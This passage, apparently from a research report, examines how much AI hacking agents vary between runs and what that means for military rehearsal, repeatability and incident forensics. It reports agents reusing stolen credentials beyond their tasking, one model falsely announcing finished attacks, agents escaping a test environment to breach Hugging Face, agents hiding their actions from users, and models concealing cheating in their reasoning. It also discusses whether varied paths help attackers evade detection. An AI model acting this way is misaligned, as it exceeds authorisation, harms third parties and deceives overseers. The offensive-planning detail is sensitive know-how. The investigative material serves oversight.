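Loss of history also makes runs differ. If one tool returns longer results than usual and the phases average 32,000 tokens, the window holds only five of them. The agent may then have a finding available in one run but not in another. Suppose the agent learns in its first phase that the logistics server and the hospital share a storage device. If the harness keeps the tasking in the fixed prefix, the agent can still see the tasking, which names the hospital, after the discovery about the storage device has dropped out of the window. The agent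 may later overload the device without any record of who else uses it.

A harness that summarised each phase in 1,500 tokens could fit 125 phases in the context window, but it loses detail when it summarises its own summaries. If each round preserves 85% of the facts, about half remain after four rounds. Noumi and colleagues therefore recommend storing essential facts separately and giving them to the model again word for word. Erdem's experiment leaves the effect of trimming open, since agents reused stolen credentials with both full and trimmed histories.

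### Changes at the provider

When a force rents a model, its agent's behaviour can change even if the force's own software and tasking stay the same. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* warns that switching model versions can substantially change trajectories, even within one model family. Providers also run separate safety classifiers, programs that decide which requests to block. Noumi and colleagues describe a project in which a component that wrote test attacks for authorised work began refusing requests it had carried out the week before, because the provider had changed its classifier. This is a single anecdote, so it does not show how often such changes occur.

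Noumi and colleagues advise using dated versions of a model, which the provider does not replace without notice, and running a fixed set of test requests before each campaign. A dated version alone may not be enough, because the provider can change the classifier without changing the model. The test requests would reveal a change made before the campaign but not one made during it.

A provider may also stop responding, as happened in Erdem's experiment. Noumi and colleagues describe an export-control order in 2026 that led a provider to suspend access to a model worldwide for 18 days. A short failure can alter a run without ending it, because the harness's retries use up time that could have gone to the operation.

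### Repeating a run and varying its conditions

Repeating a run under fixed conditions shows how much sampling and other random effects change the result, but not what happens under different conditions. Suppose the agent attacking the logistics server relies on a certain account, and succeeds 90% of the time when the account is active and 30% of the time when it is locked. If the account is locked on half of all nights, the overall success rate is 60%. A force that rehearses 100 times with the account active will see about 90 successes. Rehearsing 1,000 times with the account active would make the 90% estimate more precise, but would not reveal the overall rate.

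The error depends on how the force divides its runs among different setups of the practice network. If it draws K setups at random from the conditions it may face and runs the agent m times in each, the standard error of the estimated success rate is

SE = √( B/K + R/(K × m) )

B is the variance of the success rate between setups (0.09 in this example), and R is the average variance of a single result within a setup (0.15). More runs per setup reduce only the second term.

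| 100 runs divided into | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 setup, 100 runs | 30 points |
| 10 setups, 10 runs each | 10 points |
| 100 setups, 1 run each | 5 points |

A single run in each setup gives the best estimate of the overall rate, but makes it hard to tell whether a failure came from the setup or from chance. With ten runs in each, the planner would see about nine successes in some setups and about three in others, and could look for the reason. Noumi and colleagues suggest studying an agent's choice of actions in a similar way, by comparing repeated runs on one target with runs on different targets.

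The calculation assumes that the setups match the conditions of the operation. If the planners don't know that administrators sometimes lock the account, all 100 setups will leave it active, and the estimate will again be close to 90%.

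## How much do attacking agents vary when the task is held fixed?

Researchers have rarely run an attacking agent against the same target often enough to measure how much its runs vary. Erdem cites a survey in which studies of offensive agents typically ran each model one to ten times. Erdem's own experiment, which ran each of four models 100 times, is the main exception. Agents varied in every test that repeated an attack, but how much they varied depended on the model, on how hard the target was for it, and on whether the researchers compared the agents' paths or their results.

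### Early tests

Happe and Cito (2023), in *Getting pwn'd by AI*, gave GPT-3.5 an ordinary user's access to a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine and told it to gain full control. They ran the same program tens of times. The agent routinely succeeded, but runs differed in the commands it chose, their order, and the weaknesses it identified. The results converged over longer runs, or when Happe and Cito pooled several runs. They suspected that the model fixated on one aspect of the machine in each run, as inexperienced human testers do. They published no counts, so the size of the variation is unknown.

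For *AUTOPENBENCH*, Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) ran an agent based on GPT-4o ten times on each of two practice machines, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed. On the easier machine the agent succeeded all ten times, but it took 2 to 14 steps to get in, 3 to 13 to find the weakness that gave full control, and 1 to 11 to exploit it. On the harder machine it got in every time, but it reportedly found the weakness in 30% of runs and exploited it in 40%. The paper doesn't explain how the agent could exploit the weakness more often than it found it. A labelling error is possible, since a language model labelled the runs first and people then corrected the labels.

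Six models each attempted the easier task five times. GPT-4o succeeded every time, and four models never did. Only GPT-4-turbo's results varied between runs, with two successes in five.

### Four hundred runs against one machine

Erdem collected all 400 runs within 60 hours in March 2026. Each model received the same instructions, which described the work as an authorised security test, and attacked the same three weak services: a web application, a remote-login service and a file server. The table shows how many of these services the agents broke into.

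| Model | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 0 | 7 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 6 | 2 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 6 | 38 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 21 | 18 | 36 | 25 |

A 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the data reasonably well. For full success, the interval is 77% to 91% for Gemini and 18% to 34% for Qwen, so chance does not explain the gap between them. But no model produced the same result in all its runs.

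The models also tended to fail in different ways. In 52 runs, Qwen announced that the attack was complete when it was not, and in another 20 it gave up within three turns. GPT-4o-mini's failures included 21 runs in which it stopped too soon and 23 in which it used all 25 turns. In 49 of its 56 fully successful runs, it kept going after it had succeeded until the turns ran out, and the other seven ended when it declared the job done. Gemini ran out of turns in seven of its failed runs. In the other eight, the target did not answer the usual check for whether a machine is switched on, the first scan reported that it seemed to be down, and the agent stopped.

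By contrast, an outage at Anthropic caused all 39 of Claude's failures. By Erdem's counts, 42 runs hit at least one server error, and three of these still broke into all three services. The other 58 runs hit no errors, and all of them succeeded. If the outage was unrelated to what the agent was doing, the agent's true success rate without server errors is probably at least 94%.

### Paths, timing and found credentials

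Erdem recorded each run's path by labeling every turn with its phase, such as reconnaissance or the attack on the web application.

| Model | Distinct sequences in 100 runs | Turn of first success, mean (standard deviation) | Runs that reused found credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48 | 4.0 (0.15) | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28 | 4.0 (0.17) | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 6.0 (1.95) | 49 |
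| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 69 | 5.6 (0.93) | 57 |

GPT-4o-mini hardly ever followed the same sequence twice. Its runs were also the longest, averaging 24 turns against 16 for Gemini and 12 for Qwen. But length can't fully explain the variation, because Qwen produced more distinct sequences than Gemini despite its shorter runs.

Claude's count of 28 is hard to compare with the others because its higher temperature should have made its paths more varied, while the outage left 32 very short runs that were nearly all alike. The successful runs are more informative. Claude's 61 successes followed at most 27 different sequences, whereas no two of GPT-4o-mini's successes followed the same sequence. Claude therefore repeated itself much more, despite its higher temperature.

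Erdem also measured how much the commands varied at each turn, using entropy, which is 0 when every run issues the same command. For GPT-4o-mini, entropy reached 2.75 at the fourth turn, equivalent to a random choice among about 7 equally likely commands, and 4.56 at the sixth, equivalent to about 24. Claude's successful runs were almost identical for the first nine turns, but at the thirteenth their entropy was 4.84, equivalent to about 29 commands. By then the agent was inside the machine and choosing what to do with its access, so most of the variation in Claude's behaviour came after the break-in.

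The first successful break-in came at a predictable point, on average between the fourth and sixth turns, or roughly 15 to 30 seconds into the run. These averages exclude runs that never succeeded. They are also not fully comparable, because Erdem's software counted a different event as the first success depending on which service the agent attacked first.

A run's total time depended mostly on the tools. In the median run, the model's computation took between 4.5% of the total time for Gemini and 31% for Qwen. The largest contributor to the rest was a tool that tried to copy an entire database and hit the harness's 300-second limit. An operation's timing may therefore vary with the tools the agent happens to choose, even if the model always responds at the same speed.

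The last column of the table counts runs in which an agent found credentials on the file server and tried them on the remote-login service. The tasking did not suggest this. Claude and Gemini never did it, and trimmed history can't be the whole reason, since the harness trimmed GPT-4o-mini's history in the same way. The order of attack is a simpler explanation. Qwen went to the file server first in 63% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 82%, so they often had the credentials before they tried the login service. Claude and Gemini usually began with the web application and attacked the login service before they had found any credentials. The experiment can't separate this explanation from differences in history or in the models.

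For a planner, the variation within one model matters more than the difference between models. The Qwen agent had a roughly even chance of trying one service's credentials on another, with a 95% interval of 47% to 66%. If a password from the logistics server also opened another customer's machine, runs in which the agent tried it there could get much further than the rest.

### What the experiment did not hold fixed

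Erdem intended to use a temperature of 0.3 throughout, but the software left the setting out of its requests to Anthropic, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0. Erdem therefore reports the variety of Claude's paths separately and compares only the other three models. Qwen was the only model that kept its full history, which further complicates any comparison with it.

The tasking and the harness probably made the runs more alike. The tasking named suitable tools and listed the phases in order, beginning with the web application, so Gemini's consistency may partly reflect how closely it follows instructions. The harness prompted an agent to move on after three turns in a row on the same service, which would have got some stuck runs moving again. The 25-turn limit cut off 23 of GPT-4o-mini's runs before they finished.

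The runs were also not fully independent. Erdem set up the target machine twice, once for Claude and Qwen and once for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, instead of restoring it before each run. One of the attack tools also stored its results between runs. Only the first run against each machine started without stored results, and Erdem estimates that the other 398 saved between 5 and 30 seconds on the fourth turn. This saving is about as long as the whole time to first success, so the figure of 15 to 30 seconds should not be applied to a target the agent has never attacked.

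All four models were small or dated by March 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024, and the version of Claude Sonnet 4 used dates from May 2025. The target was also easy, with well-known weaknesses and no defenders. The experiment gives good evidence that identical tasks can lead to very different runs, but its percentages describe only these configurations.

### Results from cyber ranges

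Newer and more capable models have far fewer published runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with planted weaknesses. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a range called "The Last Ones", in which an agent starts with access to a company network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. The network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the steps.

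AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a 32-step attack, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. Three attempts completed every step, which no model had done before. The average over all ten was 22 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. AISI charts the gap between the best and worst attempts as a shaded band but does not give the numbers. At least one attempt must have completed 18 steps or fewer, so the gap was at least 14 steps, almost half the attack.

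AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. It completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial control systems, in three of ten (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. More recently, NIST, the US standards agency, reported one completion in ten attempts for Kimi K3, a model whose parameters anyone can download.

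| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

The intervals are wide because ten runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the true rate were 7%, three or more completions in ten would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and three or fewer would be just as rare if the true rate were 65%. Any rate between these two is reasonably compatible with a result of three in ten.

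The intervals for the two Mythos checkpoints overlap from 26% to 65%. Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. If both checkpoints had the same true rate, nine completions in twenty runs would split six to three or more unevenly about 37% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60% would require about 40 runs of each checkpoint. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs per configuration, which would still leave a margin of about ±18 percentage points around a rate of 50%.

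AISI has other evidence that the newer checkpoint is better, since the first could not complete "Cooling Tower". AISI concludes that capability can jump without a new model release. The two checkpoints are different configurations under one name, so a force could not assume that a success rate measured on one applies to the other.

A single run of Kimi K3 could have been very misleading. The agent averaged 17 steps over ten runs, but one run completed all 32, so the other nine must have averaged about 15. Anyone who saw only the complete run would have greatly overestimated the agent's usual performance, and most of the other runs would have given no sign that it could finish.

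These rates also depend on the test conditions. The ranges have no active defenders, and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI found that performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so some of the incomplete attempts might have succeeded with a higher limit.

### From success counts to pass@k and pass^k

The earlier calculation for three runs against the logistics server has a general form. For k independent runs with a known probability of success p,

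pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

In a test p is unknown, and researchers have only a count of c successes in m runs. Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard estimates for this case:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. The first formula gives the share of groups of k runs with at least one success, and the second gives the share in which every run succeeded.

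The first Mythos checkpoint completed the task in three of ten runs (m = 10, c = 3). Of the 120 possible groups of three runs, 35 consist entirely of incomplete runs, so pass@3 is 85/120, or 71%. Only one group consists of the three complete runs, so pass^3 is 1/120, or 0.8%. For the newer checkpoint, pass@3 is 97% and pass^3 is 17%. Both checkpoints would be quite effective for an attacker who needs one success in three tries, but too unreliable for one who needs the agent to succeed every time.

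These estimates are no more certain than the counts behind them. The first checkpoint's true success rate per attempt could be between 7% and 65%, which would put its pass@3 between 19% and 96%.

A low success rate can still be useful if failures have few consequences. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* reports that security researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model part of the Linux kernel's source code and asked it to look for a certain class of flaw. He reportedly ran the same prompt 100 times, and eight runs correctly identified a previously unknown vulnerability. By the formulas above, pass@10 is about 58% and pass^2 is 0.6%. Heelan could repeat the search as often as he liked because it didn't touch anyone's network. The formulas no longer hold on a live target, where one attempt can affect the next.

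### A larger comparison from software repair

Software repair offers much more data than hacking does. Bjarnason and colleagues gave agents 500 real programming problems that automated tests could mark as solved or unsolved. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every problem, producing 60,000 trajectories.

The overall scores were fairly stable. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Each score is an average over 500 problems, so successes on some offset failures on others. Results on individual problems varied much more, as the following figures for two of the agents show.

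| Agent | Solved on a single run | At least once in five | Five times in five | Mixed results in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym harness | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent harness | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |

The last column is the difference between the two before it. DeepSWE-preview could be expected to succeed in some of five runs and fail in others on 37.4% of the problems. It solved fewer than half as many problems in all five runs as it did in an average single run.

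The problems also differed greatly in difficulty. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each problem, it would solve about 88% of them at least once in five runs and only 0.5% in all five. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. The agent almost always solved some problems and almost never solved others, so most of the variation between runs came from the problems in between. An agent's average success rate over many targets is therefore a poor guide to how consistently it would perform against one of them.

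Setting the temperature to 0, which turns off random sampling, did not make scores more consistent. They varied about as much from run to run as at temperature 1, and sometimes more. DeepSWE-preview's success rate with the nano-agent harness fell from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2's score hardly changed. Lowering the temperature may therefore reduce some models' performance substantially without making their results more consistent.

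Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature 0 that were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one agent wrote that it would "search" for a piece of code, and the other that it would "check" the source code. The first looked in a single file and later put its fix in the wrong place. The second looked through a whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the problem.

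The comparison shows that large run-to-run differences are not limited to hacking tasks or to Erdem's harness. However, these agents were repairing software rather than attacking a network, and they faced no opponent. The comparison may therefore understate the variation in a real operation, where the target can also change.

### Do more capable models vary less?

The answer differs between the final effect of a run, the path to it, the individual actions and the wording.

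Results vary most when an agent succeeds about half the time, so as a model improves on a hard task, its results should become less consistent at first and then more consistent. No model before Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones", so the earlier models would get a perfect 1 on Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score, (2p − 1)², where p is the completion rate. The first Mythos checkpoint's measured rate of 30% gives a score of 0.16, and the newer checkpoint's 60% gives 0.04. If those rates are right, the newer checkpoint was more capable than the first but less consistent.

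Results become steady on tasks well within a model's ability. AISI has six self-contained hacking tasks that it estimates would each take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time under that limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it. AISI does not state how many attempts each model made. In its earlier tests of Mythos Preview it averaged five runs on such tasks, and five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48% on any one task. A rate that low across the whole set is unlikely, because the models succeeded on all six tasks.

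Data on software repair show the same pattern, with one large exception. Devstral-2 solved more problems than DeepSWE-preview and gave mixed results on fewer of them. But when Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2 at temperature 0 in the R2E-Gym harness, its success rate fell to 35.4%, and five attempts solved 24.9 percentage points more problems than one attempt, the widest such gap among all 12 combinations. Changing the harness can therefore make one of the steadier models the least steady.

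The number of distinct paths a model takes has no simple relation to its capability. Among the three models that Erdem ran at the same temperature, Gemini succeeded most often and took the fewest distinct paths. Qwen succeeded least often, but GPT-4o-mini took the most paths. Claude also combined a high success rate with repetitive paths, at least up to the break-in. Both results fit Yagubyan's finding that agents are more often correct when they use tools in a more consistent order, but four models on one target can't establish a rule. A more capable agent may also find more ways into a complicated network, and AISI has not published how much the paths of its ten attempts differed.

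Less is known about the two lowest levels. The only direct evidence on actions comes from Erdem's entropy figures, in which Claude's commands hardly varied at first but varied widely later. None of these experiments compared the wording of runs across models of different ability.

Even when an agent reliably succeeds, its effects beyond the stated goal can vary between runs. Claude read stored credentials in 26 of its 100 runs. In 31 of the 42 interrupted runs it had broken into nothing, so it could have read the credentials in at most 11 of them. Claude therefore read them in at least 15 of the 58 uninterrupted runs and did not in at least 32, though all 58 count as full successes. The published range results don't show this variation either, because they count only steps towards taking over the network, not what else the agent read or changed.

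## Can a run be made repeatable, or reconstructed afterwards?

An armed force can make an agent's runs more alike by controlling the model, the harness or the plan, but it can't make a whole operation repeatable because it can't control how the target responds. Reconstructing a finished run is more realistic because it depends on good records, not on the agent acting the same way again.

### Ways to make runs more alike

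| Option | What it stops varying | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed and deterministic serving | Random draws and rounding | The text the model receives, and therefore its choices |
| Pinned model version | The model's parameters | Random draws, the provider's safety classifiers, the target |
| Fewer decisions left to the model | The decisions that code now makes | The remaining decisions |
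| Ordinary code that executes high-level choices | The steps within each action | Which actions the model chooses, and when |
| A plan frozen in advance | The choice of actions during the operation | The target's responses, the timing and the effects |

Deterministic serving fixes the order of addition but is somewhat slower. It is easiest on a force's own hardware. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model with a fixed seed repeated its output exactly when it handled one request at a time, since no other requests shared the batch. Some of the newest rented models may not accept a temperature setting.

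Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable but doesn't make it better. Suppose the agent would succeed against an exact copy of the logistics server with 60% of possible seeds. With any one seed, it will either succeed every time on that copy or fail every time. Planners could pick a seed that worked, but its advantage may disappear as soon as the real server sends a reply that differs from the copy's.

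Pinning a version means using the same model parameters for every run. A force that has downloaded a model can keep it indefinitely, but a provider may retire a version that the force only rents. Pinning also makes the force depend on one model being available. Noumi and colleagues calculate that an 18-day outage each year leaves a single provider available 95.1% of the time, and that adding a second would raise this to 99.76% if the two providers' outages were independent. They call that assumption optimistic, because one regulatory action can affect several providers. The backup model would also be a different configuration, so the force would have to test it separately and might need another legal review.

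Noumi and colleagues' penetration-testing product uses fixed rules to sort the target's files before any model reads them. This leaves fewer decisions to the model and means that every later phase starts from the same list. They also recommend limiting the number of turns and requiring the model's internal messages to follow a fixed format. A turn limit stops long runs from diverging further, but it can also end a run just before it succeeds. They do not fix the temperature in their product because they accept some variation in exchange for wider exploration.

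Developers can also limit the model to high-level choices, which tested code then carries out. For example, the model might choose to interrupt the logistics service, and a program would do this the same way each time. If the program takes addresses from an approved list, the model can't mistype one, though it can still choose the wrong entry. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* describes a 2025 system by Singer and colleagues that put a simplifying layer between the model and its tools. The layer enabled smaller models to carry out attacks and improved the results of larger ones, so giving a model less to decide doesn't necessarily make it less successful.

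A frozen plan removes the model from the operation. *Good to Go* (2026) describes a system for recurring tasks in which an agent does the task once while software records its tool calls and turns them into a template. Later runs follow the template without the model, filling in current values where necessary. The system also has a fallback for failures. If a force used the model as its fallback, the agent would again be making unreviewed choices, and only after something unexpected had happened.

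Without such a fallback, a frozen plan for the logistics server would in effect be model-written malware with fixed logic. Reviewers could read every step and branch, as they could have with Stuxnet.

### Why a repeatable model does not make an operation repeatable

An agent's next action depends on the target's earlier responses as well as on the model. In a simplified version of the notation that Bjarnason and colleagues use, the model's output at step k is

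G_k = f(C, G_1, R_1, …, G_(k−1), R_(k−1))

where C is the starting text, each G is an earlier output, and each R is the environment's response to it. A fixed seed and deterministic serving ensure that f always gives the same output for the same input. They have no effect on the responses.

Suppose the agent's login worked in rehearsal, but an administrator has since changed the password. The agent now gets an error it never got in rehearsal. Its response is fully determined, so an identical copy of the agent would respond the same way, but nobody has seen that response yet.

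Even a small chance of a mismatch in each response adds up over a run. For example, suppose a run receives 20 responses and each has a 95% chance of matching the rehearsal exactly. All 20 would match only 36% of the time, and timestamps would make a full match much less likely. The harness can remove timestamps and sort lists into a fixed order before the model reads them, but it has to leave in the failed login so that the agent can respond to it.

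Fixing the plan before the run prevents the agent from taking actions that no one has seen in advance, but the plan's effects still depend on the state of the target. If the target shares equipment with a hospital, for example, the effects depend partly on how the hospital is using that equipment at the time.

### What repeatability costs

A frozen plan can't respond to anything that the people who wrote it did not foresee. Suppose a plan depends on ten assumptions about the network, and each has a 95% chance (an invented figure) of being true when the operation runs. All ten will be true 60% of the time, and the plan will fail the other 40%. An agent that could work around half of the false assumptions would succeed 78% of the time, but it would have to depart from the plan in 40% of operations, taking steps that no reviewer had read in advance.

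*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* argues that language models are well suited to situations where a failed attack has changed the target. Conventional software needs explicit instructions to discard outdated information about the network, while a model can disregard whatever no longer applies. The paper offers this as a likely reason these agents succeed but does not measure it.

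Randomness can also raise an agent's success rate. The software-repair figures from Bjarnason and colleagues suggest this for DeepSWE-preview in both harnesses, but not for Devstral-2.

| Model and harness | Success at the model's usual temperature | Success at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (temperature 1) | 20.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (temperature 1) | 19.2% |
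| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (temperature 0.2) | 63.8% |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (temperature 0.2) | 35.4% |

Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview. But some of the difference may arise because a model that always takes the highest-scoring token can get stuck repeating itself. The comparison for Devstral-2 is also limited, because its usual temperature was only 0.2, which left much less randomness to remove. The experiment doesn't show how Devstral-2 would perform at temperature 1.

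A force could use randomness during preparation and avoid it during the operation. Project Naptime, Google's framework for finding software vulnerabilities, uses independent runs to explore different hypotheses, according to *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*. A force could run an agent many times on a replica of the target network, choose a sequence of actions that worked, review it and fix it as the plan for the operation. The plan would fail wherever it relied on something true only of the replica.

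### Does varied behaviour help an attacker avoid detection?

Some security systems look for known patterns, such as a particular file or sequence of actions. If an attacker always follows the same sequence, defenders who have identified it once can recognise it in later operations. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* notes that defenders develop new detection tools in response to what attackers do. An agent that takes a different path each time would give them fewer patterns to look for.

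Erdem's experiment partly supports this argument, since GPT-4o-mini hardly ever followed the same sequence twice. But its sequences rearranged the same few phases, so a system that reacts to a single action, such as a scan, would detect that action wherever it occurred. Claude's successful runs were almost identical until well after the first break-in, and a defender who recognised their shared opening could have stopped most of these attacks before they began to differ.

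Varied behaviour may help an agent avoid detection over several operations, because defenders who detect one will not necessarily recognise the next, but it does not by itself lower the chance of detection in a single operation. If half of an agent's possible paths would set off an alarm and all the paths are equally likely, the agent has a 50% chance of setting one off. A fixed path would either set off the alarm or not, and planners might be able to find out which beforehand.

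Neither Erdem's target nor AISI's ranges had active defenders, so those experiments did not test the argument directly. A 2026 incident is also weak evidence for it. OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been hacking through other systems for two months before anyone realised. However, OpenAI maintains in its technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack. If so, a lack of monitoring explains the delay better than varied behaviour does.

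### Replaying a recorded run

Investigators can find out what happened in a finished run by replaying it from its records, without having the agent do it again. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a typical method. Software records every model output and tool result, their order, and the run's settings. In the replay, the harness runs again but receives the recorded outputs instead of new ones.

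*Chronicle* (2026) tested this kind of replay on six recorded failures, repeating each replay 20 times without calling the model, and every repetition matched the original run. This shows that the recordings were complete enough to replay, but it does not measure how consistently the model behaves. *PACE* (2026) distinguishes the two by labelling any replay that calls the model again a "non-deterministic replication".

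A replay can show the model's input, the requests it sent to the harness and how the harness responded. If the agent logged in to a hospital machine when a filter should have blocked the attempt, investigators can rerun the filter on the recorded request. If the filter lets the request through, the filter has a fault in ordinary code, which they can fix without explaining the model's behaviour.

A successful replay does not prove that the records are genuine, because a carefully forged log would also replay without errors. It also does not show effects that the agent's tools did not report, such as a delay in the hospital's backup.

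To learn whether an action was typical, investigators have to run the model again. They can rebuild the exact situation before the action, as *Causal Agent Replay* describes, and let the agent continue from there many times. If the agent logged in to the hospital machine in 3 of 100 continuations, the 95% interval for the true rate would be about 0.6% to 8.5%. They could then change one sentence of the tasking and see whether the rate fell. Both tests require the model version used in the operation, which is another reason to pin it.

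The research organisation METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Among other things, METR wants to know whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, which investigators cannot learn by replaying the original run.

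### What records investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping an agent's complete inputs and outputs, its settings and versions, and detailed information about its tools. In the logistics-server case, an investigator would use these records to answer different questions.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| All the text the model received at each turn | Could the agent still see that the hospital shared the equipment? |
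| All the model's outputs, including requests that the harness blocked | What did the agent try to do? |
| Tool requests with their full details, and the results | Which machine did the agent act on, and what did it learn? |
| Model version, seed, temperature and harness version | Which configuration ran? |
| State of the server and shared equipment before and after | What changed? |
| Time of each event | Did the interruption stay between 02:00 and 04:00? |

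A log can include every action and still be of little use. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database query but omits what the agent asked and what it received. Similarly, a log that recorded "login successful" without an address would not show whether the agent had entered the logistics server or the hospital.

Recording only the final result can hide important differences. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), an agent handled the same faulty trading record three times and decided each time to quarantine it, but it referred the case to a human only in the first run. In Erdem's experiment, too, only the full logs showed that apparent refusals by the model were server failures.

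The order of events can be hard to establish when an agent uses several machines, because their clocks may disagree. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent software OpenClaw, shows how investigators can match each tool request to its result by a shared identifier. The study also found that when one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's record can make the instruction look as if it came from a human user. A commander's lawyer would need to know whether a human or an agent gave the instruction.

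*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on input from 23 experts, recommends that reports of security incidents involving agents include the agent's memory, the account it used for each action, and how much autonomy it actually had at each point. It also recommends tamper-proof storage for everything the model read, since an agent may alter its own logs if someone has programmed or compromised it to do so. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and The Decoder reports that these included agents actively trying to hide what they had done. A force should therefore keep the logs where the agent can't change them.

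### How long records last and who holds them

A force that rents a model can record what its own harness sends and receives, but the provider may hold information that the force lacks, such as the model's full reasoning. The provider may not keep this information for long. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers could arrange for Anthropic and OpenAI to store nothing by default. This would help keep an operation secret but leave investigators with only the force's own records.

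The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which must be retained for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify which details of tool use, memory or delegation the logs must contain, and that six months may be too short to discover a slow compromise. Later amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so armed forces have to set their own rules.

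It can also be hard to prove which model was running. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that the Act points towards a need for such proof but doesn't define how to provide it. A version number in the force's log shows which model it requested, but the force has to trust that the provider supplied that model.

### Why stated reasons are weaker evidence than logged actions

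Investigators can often check a logged action against the target's records, but an agent's written reasoning is harder to check. Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its output. They also cite research in which penalising models for writing about cheating led some to hide it.

An agent's stated reasons can still help investigators decide where to look. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI's models wrote about cheating on tests before they did it. If the logistics-server agent wrote that a hospital machine looked like part of the target, investigators would have good reason to check the tasking and scan results for information about that machine. The statement alone would not prove that a misunderstanding caused the login. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* recommends establishing what the agent did and when before trying to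 explain why.

The Hugging Face incident shows how hard it can be to reconstruct runs afterwards. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), about 1,200 agents had worked together in the tests, and reviewing the records by hand in the time available would have been "completely infeasible". The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have detected a lie.

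Hjalmar Wijk, one of the investigators, told The Indian Express that the agents' reasoning often swayed the AI analysis, which he called "very credulous". OpenAI had also limited the investigation to the week of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's own report covered the full two months, but in less depth.

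## What can rehearsal show when no two runs are alike?

Good records help investigators after a run, but a force rehearses to find problems before the operation. An agent may not repeat what it did in rehearsal, so each rehearsal is only one sample of what it might do. Common behaviour appears within a few runs, but rare behaviour can take hundreds or thousands, and some never appears because it depends on something missing from the replica used for rehearsal.

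### Checking a sequence or sampling behaviour

Stuxnet is the best-known state operation with a reported rehearsal. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012, relying largely on unnamed officials, that the United States had tested the worm on centrifuges of the type Iran used at Natanz, including some that Libya had surrendered with its nuclear programme. The tests addressed only whether the worm could destroy this type of centrifuge. Once it had done so, repeating them would have added little, because the worm's logic would be the same at Natanz.

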